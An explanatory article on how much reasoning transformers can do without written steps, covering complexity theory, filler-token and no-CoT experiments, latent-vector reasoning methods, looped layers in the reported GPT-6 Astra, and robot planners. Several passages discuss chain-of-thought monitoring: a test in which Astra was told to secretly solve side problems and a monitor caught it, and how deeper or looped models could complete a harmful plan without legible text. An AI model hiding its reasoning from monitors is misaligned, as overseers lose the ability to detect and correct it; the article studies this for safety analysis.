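The worked example assumed that one layer does one step. Mathematicians have derived limits without this assumption by studying what happens when the input grows while the number of layers stays fixed. Under these conditions, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains what circuits of constant depth and moderate size can compute if their gates can take majority votes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists several problems that are outside this class if some widely believed conjectures hold, including deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets and simulating a finite-state machine.

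A finite-state machine has a fixed number of possible states and moves between them as it reads its input. A row of five different cups is an example. The cups have 120 possible arrangements, and each instruction to swap two of them changes one arrangement into another. A model can easily find the final arrangement after $n$ swaps if it writes a token for each swap, because it can record each new arrangement and apply the next instruction to it.

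Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps.

| Written steps, for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$, which probably excludes the street problem |
| About $n$ | Every finite-state machine, including the cups |
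| Any power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results follow from a general statement about $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$, the set of problems that some transformer can solve with $t$ written steps. If $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t$ steps, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2),$$

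where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The left-hand side says that a transformer with enough tokens can imitate any computer program, at a cost of one token per step of the Turing machine.

To prove this, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that imitates a Turing machine. The machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, and the transformer's tokens record what it does at each step. To find out what is on the tape at a given place, the transformer has to look back to the last token that wrote there. Attention computes averages, so a count $x$ at position $i$ of the text appears as $x/i$, and the same count at another position appears as a different number. This means the counts can't be compared directly. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore place the four numbers $x/i$, $1/i$, $-x/i$ and $-1/i$ in a vector and scale it to length 1, which cancels the division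 by $i$. Two such vectors have a dot product of 1 if their counts are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can find the right token.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, reached a similar conclusion for two more familiar problems, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. According to the summary in *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024), transformers of fixed depth can solve both if they write out intermediate steps. The survey also covers a tighter limit for transformers that, like real ones, store each number with a fixed number of bits. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which excludes even deciding whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

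Planning is probably one of these difficult problems too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about Markov decision processes, a version of the table-clearing robot's control problem in which the full state is visible. If common conjectures hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve these planning problems in general. A robot's planner may therefore need many rounds of computation for a hard enough job.

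These theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, but real models handle inputs of ordinary size, for which 100 layers is a lot of depth. In the cups example, a network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, just as it can add numbers in pairs, so 1,000 swaps take about ten rounds. A model with 100 layers can do that without writing anything. The theorems also concern transformers with ideal parameters, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a simplified form of attention and a small change to the standard architecture, and they note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is likely to be impractical. Even with these reservations, any fixed network has some limit, and emitting tokens and reading them back removes it.

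### Whether the steps have to mean anything

In Merrill and Sabharwal's definitions, a token is any symbol from a finite alphabet. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the usual proof, in which the tokens record a machine's state and the contents of its tape in a code that would look like gibberish to anyone who didn't know it. The theorems show that a transformer needs intermediate tokens for some problems, but the tokens don't have to be language. A vector that the model feeds back to its first layer would also carry information from the top layers to the bottom.

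Experiments with filler tokens remove even the code. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to solve two algorithmic problems with a row of identical dots in place of the intermediate steps. The models solved versions of these problems that they could not solve when they had to answer at once.

Each dot helps by adding a position to the text, where the network computes a hidden state at every layer. These positions can work on different parts of a problem simultaneously, and the final position can collect their results through attention. In one of the problems, the model had to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, and different positions can check different combinations. But the dots don't carry intermediate results back to the first layer, so they add parallel computation without adding serial depth. Even with a million dots,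 a network with 100 layers still couldn't do a calculation with 1,000 steps that can't be regrouped.

Pfau and colleagues also found that models have difficulty learning to use dots. When the training data mixed dots with written reasoning in which each step depended on earlier results, the models did no better with dots than without them on lists of 12 and 14 items. One model exceeded 95% accuracy on lists of 10 items, but it still scored 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

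Frontier models no longer need special training to reason over filler text. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), large models carry out multi-step reasoning over dots or counting sequences, and the hidden states at those positions contain intermediate results. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, describes a similar test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The testers added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of each question and required an immediate answer. On competition mathematics, Astra scored 77% without the numbers. Adding ten numbers raised the score by 2 percentage points, 100 raised it by 9.5, and 500 by about 12, with no further gain at 1,000. On graduate-level science questions, the largest gain was less than 4 points. On one test of strategic reasoning, adding ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

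The testers supplied the numbers, so Astra could not have used them to record anything. Its improvement in mathematics must come from the extra positions. The improvement levelled off after 500, as expected if the remaining problems needed more depth.

Training explains why models reason in English when a private code would do, which the theorems and the filler experiments leave unexplained. A language model first learns to predict human text, which includes a great deal of written-out reasoning. This gives it what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a "natural language prior", a tendency to use words as people do because that helps it predict what they write. Later training rewards correct answers, which favours whatever tokens are useful, readable or not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that this second influence has so far been weaker than the first, but that it could grow if developers scale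 up this stage of training. Models therefore need words to perform well with present methods, because words are the intermediate steps they already know how to use, but a system trained differently could use something else.

### How much a token leaves out

A token can carry much less information than a hidden state. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, one token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of systems in which language models exchange vectors, gives 15 to 17 bits per token and more than 40,000 per hidden state.

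Most tokens carry less than the maximum. A token that the model gave probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so "napkin" at a probability of 0.5 carries one bit, and a dot that was certain carries none. Even so, the ratio of 4,000 to 1 greatly exaggerates what a model loses by writing.

The figure of 65,536 bits measures storage, and a hidden state uses only a small part of it. The network computes the state from the text, so the state cannot contain information that the text lacks. After a prompt of 100 tokens there are at most $100{,}000^{100}$ different texts, and 1,661 bits are enough to tell them apart. The hidden state adds the results of work on that information, in a form that later layers can use. The text-only chess model of Harini and colleagues lacked only these results, since it could read the whole board. (The bound is much looser for a robot, whose camera images contain far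 more information than a short prompt.)

A model can also write more than one token. Just under 4,000 tokens would match the full storage size of one hidden state, and reasoning models often write that many for a single problem. As Liu notes, the practical worry is that a message of limited length may leave out something relevant.

Finally, emitting a token doesn't erase the hidden states behind it. Later positions can still access them through attention at every layer except the first, whose only input is the tokens themselves. If the robot's planner writes "napkin" when "cup" was nearly as likely, the next forward pass can recover that fact in its upper layers, but few layers then remain to use it. The token is therefore a bottleneck only for information that has to return to the first layer. When the text goes to a different model, that model has no access to the sender's hidden states,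 so anything the text leaves out is lost unless the receiver can work it out again.

### How far models get without writing

The theory sets limits but doesn't establish how much reasoning a particular model can fit into one pass. Researchers measure this by making a model answer immediately and comparing it with people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used competition mathematics to estimate how long a person needs for problems that a model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports estimates of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

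The institute warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. If the training data included the test problems or very similar ones, Astra could have reproduced memorized answers instead of working them out. Testing time was also limited.

One way to avoid contamination is to write new questions. Another LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, tested both models at least 20 times on each of 24 new prompts, most of them questions that require several facts in sequence. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 answers from each model. One question leads from a national flag to a country, its national drink, the grain used in that drink, the first three letters of the grain, and then a physicist whose first name begins with those letters. Astra answered it correctly every time and Sol 5% of the time.

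Four of the questions form a series. In the shortest, the model has to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the chemical element with that atomic number. The other three describe Belgrade increasingly indirectly.

| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
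| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The two middle results for Astra are too close to separate with 50 answers each, but the overall decline is clear. Each extra fact uses some of the depth available in a single pass. Astra's estimated limit is four or five facts when some are obscure, and Sol's is two or three. Since the questions were new, memorized answers cannot explain the difference between the models. This makes a real jump in ability more likely, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 30.9 minutes. The questions Astra gets wrong would take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes to answer.

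*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) reports a broader measurement, on tasks ranging from arithmetic, chess puzzles and sudoku to programming and detecting sabotage. The model gives only a short answer in 31 of the benchmarks and a longer one in another six, in both cases without reasoning first. The researchers record how long each task takes a person, fit a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, and use it to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, that length was 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

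*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applies the method to the new model, but the result is unreliable. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks to show at what length it starts to fail. The fitted curve was almost flat and crossed 50% at two and a half hours, with a confidence interval from 13 minutes to no upper limit. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks that Astra had nearly perfected instead gave 9 minutes. The paper puts the true value, by judgement, between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

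A commenter on the post objected to the imaginary failures. Nothing in the data shows that Astra would score zero on longer tasks, and the commenter thinks it might get half of the two-to-four-hour tasks right. The commenter would conclude only that the figure is probably above 8 minutes, if it means anything. The objection seems right about the upper end of the range, which comes almost entirely from the assumed failures.

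Astra's abilities are also uneven, which a single number doesn't show. Without written reasoning, it solved 77% of the competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. But it solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are number grids with arithmetic clues. Its success rate on KenKen fell to 50% at puzzles that take a person about 15 to 30 seconds. The estimates also depend heavily on the success rate required. At 80% instead of 50%, Astra's horizon shrinks to 1 to 1.5 minutes, with or without the imaginary benchmarks.

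Minutes of human time are therefore a poor measure of serial depth. A person may spend half an hour trying one approach to a geometry problem after another, while a network can consider many of them in parallel. A small number puzzle takes the person seconds, but each entry depends on the others. This helps explain how the mathematics estimate could rise almost ninefold even though, according to Pachocki, depth is still within twice that of GPT-4. Depth limits how much sequential work a model can do in each pass, and better training can bring the model closer to that limit. The architecture may also contribute. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses recurrent depth, running the same layers several times before emitting a token.

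Astra still has to write down intermediate steps for harder problems. In one safety test, OpenAI gave the model a programming job and told it to secretly work on math problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but each time it left reasoning that an automated monitor with access to everything it wrote could recognize.

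## Reasoning in continuous vectors instead of words

An ordinary language model writes out its intermediate steps because it can only carry a result from the last layer back to the first by producing a token. Researchers have built models that carry the result in a vector instead. Some feed the last hidden state back in as the next input. Others run part of the network several times before producing each token, and in some multi-agent systems one model sends its hidden states to another.

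### Coconut: the last hidden state as the next input

The best-known system of this kind is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built it at Meta from the smallest version of GPT-2. For part of the text, Coconut doesn't turn its last hidden state $h_t$ into a token but uses $h_t$ itself as the next input. If $e(x)$ is the vector that stands for token $x$, the input then looks like this:

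$$[\,e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\ h_i,\ h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{j-1},\ e(x_j), \dots]$$

A marker token at position $i$ switches the model to vectors, and another at position $j$ switches it back to words. Each $h$ between them is one "continuous thought".

This GPT-2 has 12 layers. With six thoughts, the model makes seven forward passes before it starts its answer, so a calculation can run through 84 layers without producing a word.

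The difficulty is in training. GPT-2 had never received its own last hidden state as an input, and no dataset contains examples of good continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues therefore started from worked solutions in text and removed the text in stages. In the first stage the model learns to write the whole solution. In the second, a fixed number $c$ of continuous thoughts takes the place of the first written step, in the third they replace the first two steps, and so on until only the question, the thoughts and the answer remain. If $q$ is the question, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the written steps and $a$ is the answer, then after $k$ replacements training minimizes

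$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\log p(s_{k+1}, \dots, s_n, a \mid q, h_1, \dots, h_{ck}).$$

The loss covers only the remaining words, so a thought doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict the words that follow.

The team tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, ProntoQA and the harder ProsQA. In ProsQA, which the team wrote, the model has to find a chain of statements that leads from a subject to the right category, avoiding many dead ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the method and several control versions.

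| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answers at once | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Staged training, identical pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Staged training, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Thoughts without staged training | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

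Written steps scored almost nine points higher than Coconut on arithmetic, but Coconut used about a third as many tokens (counting each thought as one). On ProsQA, Coconut scored nearly 20 points higher.

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to one vector being able to hold several branches of a search. In one puzzle, four categories could follow from the subject, Alex. When the researchers made Coconut switch to words after one thought, the most probable category was "lempus", at only 0.33. After a second thought, Coconut gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on a different branch and is reached through "grimpus". The first thought had evidently not ruled out "grimpus". A text model has to name one category at this point, and on this puzzle the text version reached a dead end, then continued from a statement that the puzzle didn't contain. Categories near the end of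 a chain are also easier to evaluate than those near its start, so a model that chooses later has better information.

Theory also supports this. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites a proof that, for finding a route through a network of one-way streets, the number of vector steps needed grows in proportion to the size of the network, while the number of written steps grows with its square.

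However, the control versions make it hard to credit the vectors with the ProsQA score. GPT-2 did as well as Coconut, within the margin of error, when identical pause tokens replaced the thoughts, and it still reached 95.5% when nothing replaced them. Most of the advantage over text must come from the staged training, which apparently taught GPT-2 to find the path within its ordinary layers. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not have been the bottleneck in the logic puzzles. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports a similar result for a chess model with the same kind of staged training. The model's performance did not depend on the specific content of its thoughts, either before or after it was trained further with reinforcement learning, and fell only slightly when the thoughts were removed.

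The arithmetic column is better evidence that the vectors help, because Coconut beat the pause tokens there by ten points. Pause tokens only add positions, like the dots in the filler experiments, while a continuous thought also feeds a result back to the first layer.

### How close vectors have come to written steps

Two months after Coconut, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, almost closed the gap on arithmetic for GPT-2. They replaced the stages with self-distillation, in which a single network learns from itself by doing the same problem in two ways. As the teacher, it reads the question with a full written solution. As the student, it gets only the question and produces six continuous thoughts. Both then reach the words "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's:

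$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big\lVert \mathrm{sg}(h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}}) - h^{\ell}_{\text{student}} \big\rVert_1.$$

The sum runs over the $L$ layers, and $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps this term from changing the teacher. The comparison works well at the colon because the teacher's hidden states there already contain information from the written steps. Shen and colleagues had to leave the last step out of the teacher's solution. Otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step, and its hidden states would contain little about how to work it out.

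CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K with GPT-2, compared with 44.1% for written steps. With Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, CODI scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written steps. The same model scored 30.9% when it answered directly, without intermediate steps, so reasoning in six vectors gave about four-fifths of the improvement that written steps gave, and was 2.7 times as fast.

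According to Fan and colleagues, the shortfall grows with size, and no earlier vector method matched written reasoning in mathematics above a billion parameters. Their own system, LOTUS, comes close at 3 billion. It drops the chain of thoughts, in which each vector has to wait for the one before. LOTUS places a fixed block of empty slots after the question and improves all of them together over $R$ rounds:

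$$h^{(t)} = f_\theta\big(E + h^{(t-1)} \mid q\big), \qquad t = 1, \dots, R.$$

Here $E$ is the learned starting content of the slots, and $h^{(t)}$ is their content after round $t$. During training, each slot also has to predict one particular token of a written solution. In use, the model answers directly from the vectors without turning the slots into words. It came within one point of written reasoning on GSM8K and did slightly better on average on other arithmetic sets. Its thinking phase was 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning when the written solutions were bare formulas, and 6.9 times as fast when they were full sentences.

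The solutions in these experiments are short, which favors the vector methods. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) trained small models on solutions of three lengths. CODI and their own method, C-MTP, were competitive with written reasoning when the solutions were formulas of about 25 tokens or explanations of about 62. The third set had harder competition problems, with solutions of about 350 tokens that a language model had written in its usual style. On this set, both methods fell to roughly 35% of the accuracy of written reasoning. They did not test LOTUS, whose results so far are for school arithmetic.

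Vector methods are also improving on harder mathematics. *CALR* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model reasoning in 32 vectors scored 55.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. This is almost 16 points above an earlier vector method with comparable training, whereas the lead at 2 billion parameters was only 5 points. But nobody has published a model that replaces a chain of thousands of tokens with vectors and does equally well.

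### Running the same layers several times

Recurrent depth adds computation before each token and leaves the rest of the process alone. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with a transformer of four layers. Normally the data pass through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the looped version, the output of layer 3 goes back to layer 2 until the middle pair has run three times, so the path is 1-2-3-2-3-2-3-4. The model still has the parameters of four layers, but eight layers of computation happen one after another. The depth of any such model is

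$$L = L_{\text{entry}} + R \cdot L_{\text{block}} + L_{\text{exit}},$$

where $R$ is the number of times the block runs.

Without loops, a model with 100 layers needed ten forward passes for 1,000 dependent steps. If 20 of its layers serve as the entry, 60 as a block that runs four times, and 20 as the exit, the depth is $20 + 4 \times 60 + 20 = 280$ layers, so the model needs only four passes, with three tokens between them. The formula from Sheffield and colleagues gives this model a serial depth of about 24,000 operations instead of 8,700, assuming the hidden states and the text are the same size as in the earlier example of the formula. That is a greater serial depth than that of any open-weight model they found that reasons in text.

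Developers of open models have used loops in very different amounts.

| Model | Layers stored | What repeats | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 4 | Middle 2, three times | 8 |
| Huginn | 8 | Middle 4, for example 25 times | 104 |
| Nanbeige 4.2 3B | 22 | All, twice | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | All, four times | 192 |

Huginn, from a team led by Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland, has 3.5 billion parameters. Quanta Magazine reports that it scored about 28% on school arithmetic, compared with about 4% for OLMo-7B, which has twice as many parameters and was trained for longer. The two models differ in more than their loops, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of looping. Huginn's training used a random number of loops each time, so the person running it can choose 8, 32 or 64. It can also stop automatically once another loop hardly changes its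 prediction of the next token. It used more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, a difference its designers had not trained for.

Extra loops help with some tasks much more than others. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levels off after about eight loops, while arithmetic and programming continue to improve. He also describes *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 paper that tested memory and reasoning separately. Looping almost didn't change how much information a model could store, but it made the model better at mathematics problems with several steps. This is to be expected, since repeating a layer adds computing steps but no new parameters to store facts in.

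Looping reduces the memory needed for parameters, but not the amount of computation. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much work as running 44 different layers, and the model has to store just as many intermediate results for attention. Nanbeige's developers settled on two passes because a third added little and made training slower and less stable.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, mentions savings of 50% to 90% in computing power but names no study. The most careful comparison that Raschka covers, the September 2026 paper *SMELT*, found a much smaller benefit. It tested models that run the middle half of their layers twice, with the rest of the network adjusted so that computation per token, parameter count and attention memory matched those of an ordinary model. From experiments with up to 54 billion parameters, it estimated that this looping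 reaches the same prediction error with 6.8% to 18% less training compute.

After its last loop, a looped model emits an ordinary token, and it can go on to write a chain of thought like any other model. Kahn's further claim that the final answer is a looped model's only natural-language output is therefore not true in general. Looping adds computation between tokens, while Coconut removes the chain's tokens altogether.

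### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began to release Astra, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. The report relied on one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* It described the use of the technique as limited and the chain of thought as still likely to be readable, as Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) relates. ("Neuralese" is the popular name for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.)

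OpenAI's Pachocki replied the same day that model depth, including Astra's, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to this statement. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, which would confirm that Astra has loops. But Pachocki's statement, which Raschka quotes at length, doesn't mention loops or recurrence. Raschka considers a looped design highly likely but points out that the statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

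OpenAI has publicly confirmed a ratio, but the architecture has only been reported. The ratio is hard to interpret because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with invented numbers, 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. If GPT-4 did have 120 layers, Pachocki's statement would allow Astra at most 240, and with 240 the 1,000-step calculation would take five passes instead of nine.

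Pachocki's reply implies that loops matter only because they add depth. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 100 layers would have to write down parts of the plan, where a monitor could find them. A model that ran its 100 layers ten times could finish the plan without writing anything, but so could an ordinary model with 1,000 layers. On this view, 180 layers that come partly from loops are no more worrying than 180 separate layers, which any developer could have built without attracting attention.

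The argument seems right for Astra at its present depth, but critics worry more about what comes next. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organization Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he was concerned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. A developer has to add and train parameters to deepen an ordinary model, whereas Huginn's users can go from 8 loops to 64 by changing a setting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. According to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, The Information also reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique.

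Running hundreds of loops may not be worthwhile, because every extra loop adds compute to each token, so a fixed compute budget covers fewer tokens. Astral Codex Ten infers that OpenAI found the best balance at a few loops. The choice of two passes for Nanbeige supports this inference, though Nanbeige is a very small model compared with Astra. Huginn's continued gains on arithmetic suggest that the best balance could be different for tasks that need long calculations.

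### Sending hidden states to another model

Models can also send each other vectors, such as their hidden states, instead of text. This can spare the receiver from reconstructing the sender's intermediate results. In Interlat, the sender passes on its last hidden states, and a small trained network called an adapter fits them to the receiver. The LLAMIA experiment also uses an adapter, LatentBridge, to carry the chess engine's evaluation into a language model.

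An adapter is necessary because hidden states have no common format. An engineer could shuffle the order of the numbers in all of a model's hidden states, rearrange its parameters to match, and get a model that writes exactly the same text. A receiver used to the old order would make nothing of the shuffled vectors. Two models from different training runs differ in far more than the order, and often their hidden states are not even the same length. The adapter therefore has to learn a function

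$$A : \mathbb{R}^{d_1} \to \mathbb{R}^{d_2}$$

from the sender's vectors, which have $d_1$ entries, to vectors with $d_2$ entries that the receiver can use. If ten different models had to exchange vectors directly in both directions, they would need 90 such functions, and replacing one model would make 18 of them useless. The same ten models can exchange English without any preparation.

Two copies of the same model avoid most of this problem because their hidden states represent information in the same way. But the last hidden state still differs from the vectors that the first layer normally receives. CODI passes each thought through a small extra network before feeding it back, and Coconut's training largely teaches the model to use its own hidden states as input.

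The benefit of vectors can be large, as it was when LLAMIA outperformed the text-only version, but the sender in that experiment was a chess engine, which doesn't produce language. A language model can write a longer message, so vectors should have less of an advantage between two language models, especially when the message is short enough for the receiver to work out what it leaves out.

### Why models still reason in text

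The theory doesn't require written steps to be words, but nearly all capable models use words. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay that predates the report about Astra, reports that no neuralese model works at scale despite considerable effort. It uses the term "neuralese" only for hidden computation that runs for at least 100,000 heavy serial operations without passing through text, and a few loops would not reach that threshold.

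Models learn to reason in words by imitating the written reasoning in human text, but no comparable record exists for reasoning in vectors. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut only on questions and answers, without the stages that use written solutions, it scored 14.4% in arithmetic, slightly below the version that answered at once. CODI and LOTUS also learn from written solutions, so all three models have depended on words during training even though they reason without them. Luke Zettlemoyer, a language researcher at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that a continuous space also opens up many possibilities that won't be helpful. Hao suspects that Coconut would have done better if it had learned to reason in vectors from the beginning, but his experiments could not test this because they started with a GPT-2 that was already trained.

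Text is also much faster to train on. Since a written solution is known in advance, the network can process all its tokens in one forward pass and learn from every position at once. Continuous thoughts don't exist until the model has computed them, and each depends on the one before. Coconut needs $n+1$ passes in sequence to train on $n$ thoughts, which is tolerable for six and slow for several hundred. C-MTP gets around this by fixing the thoughts beforehand. It cuts the written solution into groups of $s$ tokens and defines each thought as the average of their vectors:

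$$z_i = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} e\big(c_{(i-1)s+j}\big),$$

where $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the solution. All the thoughts are then available at the start, and one pass is enough. In return, the number of thoughts depends on the length of the text, and a thought can contain nothing but a blend of word vectors. LOTUS avoids the long sequence by filling all its slots in parallel, but it too needs written solutions to tell the slots what to contain.

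Choosing a token also removes small errors. Say a model has worked out that 18.5 − 8.5 = 10, and its hidden state is slightly off. If it writes "10", the next step starts from exactly ten. If it feeds back the vector, the next step inherits the error. A simple model of this is

$$\epsilon_{k+1} = a\,\epsilon_k + \delta,$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the error after $k$ steps, each step adds a new error $\delta$, and $a$ is the factor by which a step magnifies the errors it receives. With $a = 1.05$ and no error at the start, the total is about 7 times $\delta$ after six steps and about 2,600 times $\delta$ after a hundred. If training brings $a$ below 1, the error stays bounded, so a network could in principle learn to correct itself. This may be part of the reason why vector methods do well on short solutions and badly on long ones, although the experiments by Yerram and colleagues don't separate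 it from the difficulty of training.

According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), rounding to a token makes precise computation possible but commits the model to one path, perhaps too early. If the model writes "11", every later step starts from exactly eleven. This fits the results for Coconut, which did worse than text reasoning in arithmetic, where exact intermediate values matter. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) tries to keep both advantages with a model that writes the most important fifth of the tokens in each step and compresses the others into vectors.

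The remaining obstacle is reinforcement learning, which developers use to turn a language model into a strong reasoner. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. In its basic form the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $R$ is the reward for one attempt. The formula needs the probability of every choice the model made. A token has one, because the model drew it from a distribution. A continuous thought has none, as *SLPO* (2026) points out, because the network computes it directly from its input. The same question therefore produces the same thoughts on every attempt, and training has no alternatives to compare.

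Researchers can restore the element of chance. CoLaR, an earlier vector method that Yerram and colleagues tested, predicts a mean and a spread for each thought and samples the thought from that distribution. It can still be unclear how much a thought contributed to the result, since a good thought can precede a wrong answer. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) addresses this by sampling several thoughts for each question and several answers from each thought. If six of eight answers from one thought are correct and only two of eight from another, training favours the first thought. Evaluating each thought therefore requires generating several answers. With written reasoning, developers can apply the standard method to the whole text as it is.

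## Robots: words or vectors between planning and movement

Unlike a chatbot, a robot has to produce movement, so a written command is an extra step. Robot builders added this step in the early 2020s so they could use existing language models. Many newer robots shorten or skip it. An experiment from October 2026 separates what the words contribute during training from what they contribute while the robot is working.

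### Commands and programs

SayCan, a robot system from 2022, picks each step from a fixed list of skills, such as "pick up the sponge". As Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, describe it, SayCan weights a language model's suggestions by learned estimates of what the robot can do. In symbols, it chooses the skill

$$k^* = \arg\max_k\; p(k \mid I)\,V_k(o_t),$$

where $p(k \mid I)$ is the language model's rating of skill $k$ as the next step for instruction $I$, and $V_k(o_t)$ estimates whether the skill would succeed in the present situation. Suppose a person asks the robot to wipe the table and no sponge is in view. The language model might rate "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "look for a sponge" at 0.3. If the estimates of success are 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

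A planner with a fixed list of skills can only combine those skills. If a person asks it to move a drinks can a bit to the right, it writes "pick up", "move a bit right" and "put down", which fails unless someone has already built a skill for the second step. Liang and colleagues at Google had the language model write a short Python program instead. The program can call functions that locate objects in the camera image and functions that move the gripper. To move the can, the program moves the gripper to it, closes the gripper, adds 0.1 to one coordinate of the gripper's position, and opens the gripper. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the model writes that function too.

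A program can also react to events without further help from the language model. If the instruction is to keep nudging a block to the right until it passes a bowl, the model writes a loop once, and ordinary software runs it, checking the block's position after every nudge.

The team tested this in simulation on tasks with several steps, such as putting blocks into bowls of matching colours. They compared it with a language model that planned in English and with CLIPort, which goes from the instruction to the movement without a written plan. CLIPort had learned from 30,000 demonstrations, while the two language-model planners had only a few examples in their prompts. The table gives success rates, with 50 trials per task.

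| Request | CLIPort | Plan in English | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar instruction and details | 79% | 86% | 97% |
| Familiar instruction, new objects or places | 37% | 88% | 98% |
| New instruction, new objects or places | 0% | 64% | 80% |

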